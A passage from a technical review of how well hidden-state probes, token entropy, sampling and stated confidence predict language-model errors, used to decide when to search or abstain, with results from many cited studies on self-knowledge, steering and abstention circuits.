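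The rule can stop too soon. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5 and the estimate falls to 0.4, but another 100 tokens would move it to either 0.8 or 0 with equal probability. If the system continues and abstains only in the second case, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for stopping at once. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with accurate estimates, their rule is never worse than deciding from the prompt. To prove that it is also never worse than deciding at a single later check, they have to assume that solutions with poor prospects don't recover before that check.

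Fu and colleagues propose a related procedure in which the model reasons about the question, judges whether it can answer, and only then writes the final answer. They found firmer yes/no scores during reasoning, but that doesn't show that judging at this point improves decisions. Davidov and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for judging partway.

### An early gate and a later check

Another compromise is to use an early reading that takes little compute to decide which answers get a check that takes more. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes one such system, HaluGate, for software that directs requests to different models. A small classifier first determines whether the request needs fact-checking, and the system skips the check for those that don't, such as a request for a poem. For the rest, a detector marks doubtful stretches of the answer, and a third model classifies each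 one as either contradicting the supplied documents or only lacking support in them.

The classifier exempts 40% to 60% of requests, which reduces the average compute used for checking by about the same proportion. However, it sorts requests by type and doesn't estimate whether the model can answer correctly, so it would send a question about Jane Austen and one about her first Danish translator to the same check.

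An early probe could sort the factual questions further. Suppose the system searches immediately for the 20% of questions with the lowest scores, answers the top 50% without a check, and answers the remaining 30% but checks each answer by sampling ten more. With 20-token answers, this takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.3 × 200 = 76 output tokens per question before any searches, compared with 220 if the system wrote and checked an answer to every question.

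This design is weak because it doesn't check the top 50%. If the model is confident of an invented fact before it answers, as GPT-5.4 and Claude often were, the error reaches the user unchecked. A developer can limit this by raising the upper threshold until few labelled errors pass it, but this requires more checks.

The table compares the main designs. The extra cost is relative to a probe on the question, and the delay is the time before the system can act on a flag.

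| Design | Extra cost | Delay | Reliability | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | None | None after prefill | AUROC 0.63–0.70 (Kale's probes) | Hidden states, labelled questions |
| Distilled predictor | None in use | None after prefill | AUROC 0.65–0.73 (Kale's probes) | Hidden states, labelled questions, finished answers for training |
| Stated confidence before answering | A short query | The query | AUROC 0.50–0.77 (GPT-5.4 and Claude) | Text only |
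| Stopping partway | Part of each flagged answer | Part of the answer | On competition problems, better than prompt-only or single early checks | Hidden states at every token, control of generation |
| Probe on the finished answer | ra, plus a short prompt in Kale's version | The whole answer | AUROC 0.67–0.76 (Kale's probes) | Hidden states, labelled answers |
| Stated confidence after answering | ra and a query | The whole answer and the query | AUROC 0.61–0.79 (GPT-5.4 and Claude) | Text only |
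| Semantic entropy from ten samples | ra and ten more answers | The whole answer, then grouping, if samples run in parallel | AUROC 0.79 on average (Farquhar and colleagues, other models and questions) | Text only, a second model to group answers |
| Early gate, then a check | Fewer checks than checking every answer | None for questions flagged early, the answer and check for others | Limited by confident errors that pass the gate | Depends on the gate and the check |

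## Whether the trigger needs the model's own state

A probe can do well in comparisons like these without measuring anything specific to the model it reads. Most language models can name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, but few can name its first Danish translator. A probe that had learned only that questions about obscure people are hard would flag the second question but not the first, and it would usually be right. It could also flag long calculations. Such a probe would measure how hard a question is for models in general, which a program could estimate from the question's text alone.

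Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways datasets make this easy. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can rely on the subject without learning which history questions the model can answer. Even a guess is often right on a yes/no question, so a probe can safely predict success there. Answer keys can also be incomplete. A key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks "mathematics" wrong, and the probe learns that the model tends to fail on questions of this type.

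They make a related criticism of SelfAware, the dataset Wagner used. The question "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable however much the model knows about mountains, so the label doesn't depend on the model.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

The most direct control is a classifier that is given the question but not the model's internal state. Seo and colleagues train one to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly, using the output of a sentence encoder run on the question. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store much of the knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model. They compare this classifier with a small neural network that takes Llama's hidden state before the answer as input. The table gives AUROCs for four datasets, each in its original form and in a harder version.

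| Test questions | Question text only | Llama's hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, subjects not in training | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka (mixed question types) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new subjects, no two-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
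| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, a classifier that sees only the question's text reaches an AUROC of 0.83, which would look like a good result for a hidden-state probe. When the test covers new subjects, both classifiers score lower, but the hidden-state probe's lead grows from 0.06 to 0.13. The lead also grows on HotpotQA, barely changes on Mintaka and shrinks by more than half on Explain.

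Seo and colleagues attribute this lead to the model's self-awareness. They probably overstate its role, because an 8-billion-parameter model also understands the question better than a tiny encoder does, and that may explain some of the lead.

They also tested a simpler signal by telling the model to answer in one word and averaging its highest probabilities for the first token. On the original ParaRel questions, this score was 0.69, far behind the probe, but on new subjects it reached 0.73 and beat the probe. Token probabilities hold little information about a question's subject or type, so it is hard for a score based on them to use either as a shortcut.

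The wording-only classifier that Kazei compared with probes works in a similar way, and it also uses any year mentioned in the prompt. The year matters because, if a test mixes easy old facts with recent events, a correctness probe can end up detecting whether the question mentions 2025 instead of whether the model will answer correctly.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* had small models write the conclusions of logical proofs. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new kinds of problem better than any probe that read the model's internal states before it answered.

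### Reading another model's hidden states

A stricter control replaces the small encoder with a second language model of similar size. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to look for "privileged knowledge", defined as information about a model's correctness found only in that model's internal states.

They gave the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and saved each model's hidden state at the question's last token, at every fifth layer. They then trained a separate probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether Llama would be right, using Llama's results as the labels. They added an 8-billion-parameter text-embedding model as a fourth source. If Llama's states contain relevant information that the others lack, the probe trained on them should be the most accurate.

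On the full test sets, the trigger usually didn't need the model's own state. For Llama and Qwen, on both factual questions and mathematics, the best probe on another model did about as well as the probe on the model itself. Gemma's own states had a small advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just represent questions better.

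Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a difference was hidden by how often the models agreed. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose a probe on Gemma predicts Gemma's own results perfectly. If the same predictions are used for Llama, they will be right on about 80 of 100 factual questions and wrong on the other 20, even though the probe has no information about Llama.

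They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where the two models had opposite results. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could predict Llama's result by reversing Gemma's. On this subset, the probe on the model's own states beat the probes on other models in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset.

They repeated the test with Qwen3 32B added, both as a model to predict and as a source of hidden states. For the questions where the models disagreed, the table shows how much higher the AUROC was with the predicted model's own states than with the best other model's states, averaged over layers.

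| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All the gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's is. The gains are also small and start from a low base. The paper gives each gain as a share of the distance between the other model's probe and a perfect score, so we can work out the AUROCs. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, which makes the distance 0.50. The other model's probe therefore scored about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own scored about 0.53. Even at the best layer, the probes on the three smaller models scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on the factual datasets. A probe on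 a model's own state is thus only slightly better than chance on the questions where that state should matter most.

The gains may also overstate how much the model's own states contribute. A probe that predicts Llama's success from Gemma's states learns to treat signs of Gemma's success as signs of Llama's, since the two models usually succeed or fail together. Those signs mislead the probe on the disagreement subset, where Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds. Some of the gap between the two probes may therefore come from private information in Gemma's states that hurts the probe reading them, rather than from information in Llama's states that helps the other probe. That would still be evidence that models hold private information about their own success, but a trigger for Llama would gain less from Llama's states than the gap suggests.

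The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, became reliable between about 25% and 40% of the way through the network, and grew after that. Ashuach and colleagues think this fits with each model looking up facts in its own memory.

In mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage at any layer. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, probes on other models did better at most layers, although each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 problems. Their explanation is that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can represent. Davidov and colleagues argue that the success of a long solution depends on steps that come after the question, which may also explain the result. The probes read the states only at the end of the question, so the result doesn't show what a model's states contain while it works on the solution.

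In a further test, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' lead over chance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K, where the nouns are things like "savings account". So most of the signal on the factual datasets is familiarity with the things mentioned. Because the probes still use the model's own hidden states, that familiarity could reflect how well known those things are in general or how well this particular model knows them.

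### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a signal's scores for a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out question difficulty as the reason the scores differ. This test works for signals computed from a draft answer but not for those computed before generation, which give both answers the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applies the test to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token.

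The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe read the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

Most of that lead disappeared on a second set of 1,164 harder questions, where Kirin added facts about the question to the baseline, such as prompt length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase was −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero.

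When both answers in a pair were to the same question, the probe still scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so its score reflected more than the question's difficulty. However, a simple classifier that used only the words of the same 48 tokens was right in 75%. Both did best when the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one, which suggests that they were detecting signs that an answer was rushed. On school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, close to chance.

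Kirin then tested whether the early reading would improve decisions about when to abstain. The baseline used the number of other sampled answers, out of three, that agreed with each answer, along with the answer's length, its token probabilities and the features of the question. Adding the probe changed the area under the risk–coverage curve by less than 0.001.

A system that already samples several answers has little reason to add such a probe. But the baseline needed four finished answers, so the result isn't evidence against the probe where generating them takes too much compute. The probe may also catch errors that every sample repeats. Among the 1,855 answers that all the others agreed with, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, though only 36 of those answers were wrong.

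### Triggers that never read the model

If question difficulty explains most of what a probe measures, a system could decide when to search without reading the model's internal states. Adaptive-RAG (2024), an early example, uses a separate, smaller language model, T5-large, to sort questions by whether they need no search, one search or several.

In tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, this classifier predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B knew the answer with an AUROC of 0.71 on 2Wiki, compared with 0.37 for SeaKR's internal-state score. On TriviaQA, the classifier's AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. A question's wording is a fairly good guide to how many facts it combines, but not to whether a particular model knows one of them.

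*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 features of this kind with the same model and six datasets. They include how many Wikipedia page views each person or thing in the question gets, how often its name appears in a large collection of text, how many facts a knowledge graph lists about it, and whether the question asks for a count, a comparison, or a yes-or-no answer. The table compares two groups of these features with max entropy, the uncertainty measure that did well on TriviaQA in the earlier comparison.

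| Rule | TriviaQA: correct | Searches | HotpotQA: correct | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| Always search | 61.0% | 1 | 41.0% | 1 |
| Popularity | 63.2% | 0.15 | 41.0% | 0.94 |
| Question type | 64.0% | 0.29 | 39.6% | 0.88 |
| Max entropy | 65.0% | 0.22 | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| Perfect trigger | 73.6% | 0.36 | 46.0% | 0.71 |

Marina and colleagues conclude that external features match methods based on the model's uncertainty and need fewer model calls. The scores are close mainly because neither kind of trigger improves much on choosing once per dataset whether to search. Using the better of "always search" and "never search" for each dataset would average 38.9% over the six datasets. The best group of external features for each dataset, picked after the fact, averages 39.2%, max entropy 39.4% and a perfect trigger 47.1%.

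Two of the seven groups also depend on what they are supposed to replace. One uses scores obtained by asking the language model in advance how well it knows each person or thing. The other measures whether the retrieved documents are relevant, which requires a search for every question.

Still, the decision rule needs only a good estimate of p, the chance that the model is right unaided, whatever the source of that estimate. A trigger that measures only difficulty can save searches and prevent errors. The objection matters because a developer might get the same estimate from a classifier that works with closed models and can run before the question reaches the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a predictor trained on past answers can transfer without retraining to models from other families and outperform predictors trained for those models. A subject's popularity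 might also help estimate q, the chance of being right after a search, because well-known subjects have more documents to find.

If the model is running anyway, using its hidden states takes almost no extra computation, and they represent the question better than a small encoder does. They should matter most when a model's knowledge is unusual. If a publisher fine-tunes a model on its own archive, for example, the model may know every Danish translator of Austen, but a trigger based on page views would still search for them because their pages get few views.

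### When the questions, the prompt or the model change

When Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved uncertainty-based triggers to new datasets, answers stayed almost as accurate, but the triggers often became much worse, and never better, at identifying which questions the model could answer without searching. Accurate answers are weak evidence that a trigger has transferred, because searching too often doesn't reduce accuracy on most of these datasets. The researchers conclude that features based on internal states are the hardest to transfer, but they infer this from the complexity of the functions these features produce. Their transfer tests found no significant difference between most methods.

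Changing the prompt can shift every score at once. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. The gap between its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the threshold on that gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. When the question was worded differently, the same threshold gave accuracies between 63% and 83%.

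The ranking itself was more stable, with one exception. When the model had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of words such as "YES" and "NO", a 4-billion-parameter version ranked almost every pair the wrong way round in one arrangement. These models were judging a conclusion and not their own ability, but Internal Confidence relies on the same kind of yes/no score, so it is exposed to the same problem. Chen and colleagues designed it to need no training, partly to avoid the risk that trained probes may not carry over to new models and subjects.

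A developer who knows roughly what share of cases should be positive can fix the threshold without labels. Half the conclusions in the same experiment were valid, so the threshold could be set at the median score, which also gave 81%.

Longer contexts are mostly untested. These studies use single questions or short problems, so their results are a poor guide to performance on a question that follows 20 pages of conversation. In the logic tasks, longer prompts usually meant harder problems, so a probe trained on those tasks could predict that the model will fail on a long prompt even when the extra text contains the answer. A classifier given only the question can't take account of a helpful document earlier in the conversation.

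Results conflict on whether a probe still works after the model's weights are updated. The closed-book probe in Search-G1 fell to chance as training changed the model. Kirin trained probes on Ouro-RLTT to rank finished answers by quality, and found that they worked almost as well on two related models as probes trained on those models.

The difference may come from what the probes predict. The quality of a finished answer doesn't depend on which model reads it, but training changes which questions a model can answer. In a test on only 16 questions, Kirin used the ranking probes to predict which of the model's own answers were right, and they scored at or below chance.

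### Tests to run before relying on a trigger

1. Check the labels by hand. When Kirin limited solutions to 224 tokens, 61% of the answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that could be graded were correct, so many of the earlier "errors" were unfinished solutions. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict length.
2. Train cheap rivals on the same questions, using the text, the question type and the popularity of the subject. This needs plenty of data. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.07 either way, which can hide a lead of 0.05. With 1,000 of each it is about 0.02. Anyone who wants to claim that the trigger measures self-knowledge should also test it on questions where two models disagree.
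3. Hold out whole subjects, and report results without yes/no questions. A random split puts the same subjects in training and test, which flatters the probe.
4. Compare the complete system with always searching, never searching, and searching at random equally often. A trigger that can't beat the random version is adding nothing to the search rate.
5. Use the exact prompt of the finished product, including its system instructions and some long conversations, and set the threshold there.
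6. Keep a fixed set of labelled questions and run it again after every change to the model, the prompt or the search engine. Between these checks, track the share of questions that the trigger flags. A sudden jump means that either the questions or the scores have shifted, and it can be spotted without any labels.

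## Where each design assumes self-knowledge lies

A trigger can pass all of these tests even if its designers are wrong about why it works. Each design assumes that a model's knowledge of what it knows is in a particular place, and different findings would count against each assumption.

| Design | Where it looks for self-knowledge | What would count against the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | The hidden state that the question produces | The state predicts success no better than the question's difficulty does |
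| Entropy trigger | The probabilities of the next tokens | Wrong answers have token probabilities as high as right ones |
| Sampling | The spread of possible answers | The model repeats its errors in every sample |
| Probe on the answer, or P(True) | The hidden states once an answer exists | A reading before the answer does just as well |
| Model trained to call search, such as Search-R1 or Search-G1 | Weights shaped by the training | The model learns new facts but still searches for them |

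On full test sets, *Masked by Consensus* found that another model's hidden states usually predicted success about as well as the model's own. Semantic entropy is zero when every sample repeats the same error. Kale's probes were better than chance before the model answered and improved afterward, so neither moment has all the information.

These assumptions concern where an outside system can find the signal. Claiming that the model itself uses the signal to decide whether to answer is a stronger claim. A trigger can work even if the model doesn't use the signal, but we would then have less reason to say that the trigger reads the model's self-knowledge.

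### A memory store or a set of clues

Psychologists disagree about what produces the feeling of knowing, and their two accounts help to separate two things a model's internal signal could reflect. On Hart's direct-access account, people check whether the memory is there, even if they can't yet retrieve it. On Koriat's accessibility account, they infer whether it is there from how much comes to mind and how strongly. Someone asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* might think of governesses, Yorkshire and the name Brontë, and wrongly feel sure of knowing the author.

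The two accounts usually predict the same judgement, because when someone knows a fact, related facts tend to come to mind. They differ when a lot of wrong information comes to mind. Direct access then predicts low confidence, since the right answer isn't in memory, while accessibility predicts high confidence, since so much came to mind.

Fu and colleagues tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge whether it could answer, using 1,149 trivia questions that the model got wrong in all 16 sampled attempts. The average yes/no score was 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when more than 80% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer. Only 31 questions were in the latter group, and the overall correlation was a modest 0.24, but it was in the direction Koriat's account predicts.

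In a second test, they put short texts before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the correct answer.

| Text before the question | Average yes/no score | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

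False sentences on the right subject raised the model's confidence more than true ones did, while its accuracy fell slightly. If the confidence score were a noisy reading of a memory store, that might explain why unrelated words lowered it, but it would not easily explain why false sentences raised it. The model seems to base its confidence partly on how much relevant material is available.

Fu and colleagues didn't run the tests on an untrained copy, so the training itself might have taught the model to rely on such clues. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about taking a second confidence reading after a search. A wrong document on the right subject could raise the score, and leftover text from an earlier topic could lower it and trigger a needless search.

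Inference from clues can still produce a useful signal. The same trained judgement ranked the model's right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.8 on new trivia questions. It will fail mainly where the clues are misleading.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A hidden state contains far more information than the model needs for its next decision. The state for a question about a novel's first Danish translator probably reflects that the question is about Denmark, and a probe could learn that the model often answers such questions incorrectly. But this information might not affect whether the model answers with a name or "I don't know".

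To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The usual method is activation steering, which adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, describe two earlier studies with opposite results. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) erased the part of the hidden state that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and the models became worse at abstaining. Sanyal and colleagues (2025) found a direction for whether a model treats a mathematics problem as solvable, but pushing along it left the final answers unchanged.

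The second result looks like a signal that the model carries without using. However, the best direction for reading something is often a poor one for changing it, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show with a family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, such as true and false statements, and Σ describes how the states vary within each group. I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain difference of averages, and a smaller one corrects more for the variation within groups.

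Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 among true statements and among false ones. The first averages 1 point higher for true statements. The second has the same average for both groups, but within each group it has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The second number alone can't separate the groups, but it helps to estimate how much of the first is noise. The best probe subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 if the numbers are normally distributed. Pushing the state along that direction would also lower the second number, even though its average is the same for true and false statements.

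Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing pushes that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For the sentiment of reviews, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages, though other directions did better. A failed push along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information. The weaker effect of probe directions may also explain Sanyal and colleagues' result.

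### Recognising a name

Some of the clearest interventions concern whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. Boosting the first kind could make a chat model invent details about unknown subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss, and boosting the second could make it refuse questions about well-known ones.

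The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, before chat training, yet their features affected the chat model's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour declining are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. For an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the default, so the model declines.

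This supports the assumption behind pre-generation probes, because the question alone activates these features and they affect what the model does. But recognising a name is different from knowing the requested fact. If a model is asked who first translated Jane Austen into Danish, her name could suppress the refusal even if the model has never seen the translator's name. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar error, in which the model was asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher and named one that the researcher hadn't written.

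### Confidence and the choice to abstain

Confidence in an answer could also drive the decision to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o first had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o gave each option it chose, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions.

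They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence from the first round predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search found related text did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Still, confidence explained only a small part of the variation in its choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit.

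For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The steering direction was the average hidden state on 25 high-confidence questions minus the average on 25 low-confidence ones. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

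That division is less informative than it sounds because the researchers measured confidence as the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining. The same gap determines whether a model that picks the most probable option answers or abstains. The experiment shows that a direction in the middle layers controls this choice, but it can't cleanly separate confidence from a tendency to pick the fifth option.

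The steering also shows that a model can act on a signal that poorly predicts its own accuracy. When steered towards low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions, presumably those it was most confident about, and got 59.2% of them right. When steered towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. A probe on its hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

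That hidden state did contain a good deal of information about the model's confidence, since Kumaran and colleagues could predict from it both the probability of the chosen option and the confidence the model would later state in words. Each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was known, so neither captures everything the model uses. Kumaran and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same lead author, *How Do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for the finding that models evaluate their answers internally while generating them, even when nobody has asked for a confidence rating.

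The hidden state at the end of the question, before the four options, barely predicted either measure. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends on the options, since a hard question becomes easy if the wrong ones are absurd. The result is therefore a reason to probe the hidden state at the end of the whole prompt, but it doesn't tell us much about probing open-ended questions.

### When the signal to abstain loses

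In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to explain why models answer even if they contain a signal that they can't, by examining how the contributions of a network's parts add up. Before the model writes anything, they compute a margin, which is the score of the most likely first word of an answer minus the score of the most likely first word of an "I don't know". If those scores are 12 and 9, the margin is 3 and the model will probably answer.

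The margin is roughly the sum of contributions from all the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open or close every gate, and kept the parts whose gates did not yield to it. The median share of parts kept was 5% across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

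The margin was higher for answerable questions in every model and dataset, but it was still above zero for 27% of the unanswerable ones. According to the paper, parts of the model that favour answering push it towards an answer in the earlier layers, and parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse this.

Amplifying the two groups up to threefold had the expected effects. Amplifying the abstaining parts cut the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. Removing the parts that supposedly favour answering unexpectedly made the models answer more often, with far more decisions switching from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%).

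The paper's explanation is that these parts separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That fits the method's labelling, which counts a part as favouring answers if its contribution to the margin is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, even if it lowers the margin on both. The circuit matters for the decision, but the claim that an early lead is followed by a late, weak correction is less certain.

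A small network that read only these parts made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Some of this gain probably came from a better threshold. But the AUROC also rose, from 0.78 to 0.86, so the separate parts contain information that is lost when the model adds them. This favours reading hidden states over output probabilities, at least for unanswerable questions. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

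Xiros and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a model represents about a problem and what it then says. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing information or adding a contradiction. They trained probes on the hidden states from seven models' solutions, one to predict whether the problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable.

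The probes for the model's response were more accurate (AUROC 0.83 to 0.94) than the probes for solvability (0.66 to 0.87). When a prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, 19% to 35% of unsolvable problems changed classification only on the response probe, and 7% to 18% only on the solvability probe. Xiros and colleagues conclude that invented solutions mostly reflect a change in the model's response, while its knowledge of solvability stays more stable.

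The experiment gives only limited support for this. The hidden states are taken while the model writes its solution, so the probe for the model's output can partly read text already written, which changes with the prompt. The "knowledge" probe is trained on each problem's true label, so it might detect that a number is missing even if the model has inferred nothing from this.

### Confident errors

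Wrong answers to answerable questions are harder to influence. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, allowing "I don't know", and collected one main answer and five samples per question. They studied only the errors where none of the six answers was right. An error counted as confident if at least four samples repeated it, and as uncertain if at most two did. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose when they pushed the hidden states towards "unknown".

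| Main answer before steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answer | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain error, pushed in a random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

The pushes changed confident errors about as little as they changed correct answers. The model may represent a confident error as something it knows, in which case its self-knowledge is wrong. A simpler explanation is that repeated samples keep producing the same answer when it has a large lead over the alternatives, and a push of fixed size is less likely to overcome that lead. Consistent with this, random pushes also changed uncertain errors more than confident ones.

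The direction may also be part of the problem. Sadeghi and Becker computed it by comparing questions where none of the six answers was correct with the rest, but the models had declined 68% to 92% of the questions in the first group, so it may mostly be a direction for declining. A direction computed from wrong answers alone might do better on confident errors, but they didn't compute one.

Their probe on the question also flagged confident errors less often than uncertain ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. It separated the two kinds of error no better than the entropy of the first answer token did. Reading hidden states did not help here with the errors it is supposed to help with, those that sampling misses because the model repeats them.

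### Teaching a model new facts

If a model's self-judgement came directly from its memory, learning a fact should change that judgement. Fu and colleagues tested whether it does. They first looked for where the judgement forms. They asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a question, corrupted the question's subject, such as a novel's title, and then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layer brought back the original yes or no.

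Restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 across six wordings of the request. Earlier work had traced factual recall to about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues infer that the judgement concerns the model's knowledge and is separate from recall.

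The late peak could also come from the process of producing a reply. The effect in the deep layers came mainly from the tokens just before the reply, where the network prepares its next word. Restoring those states might bring back a "yes" to any question, even one unrelated to the model's knowledge. The same late pattern appeared when the judgement was wrong, so it shows where the reply forms rather than where the model judges its own knowledge correctly.

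They then trained seven models on new facts and compared the yes/no judgement before and after. The last column shows the models' AUROC after further training in judging themselves.

| Model | Accuracy before | After new facts | AUROC before | After new facts | After judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
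| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose in every model, but the AUROC fell in six of the seven. Most of the drops were small, between 0.02 and 0.04, and the two smallest models had almost no signal to begin with. Only the 3-billion-parameter model fell sharply, to near chance. Still, a drop in six of seven models is evidence against the idea that a model's judgement of what it knows stays up to date on its own.

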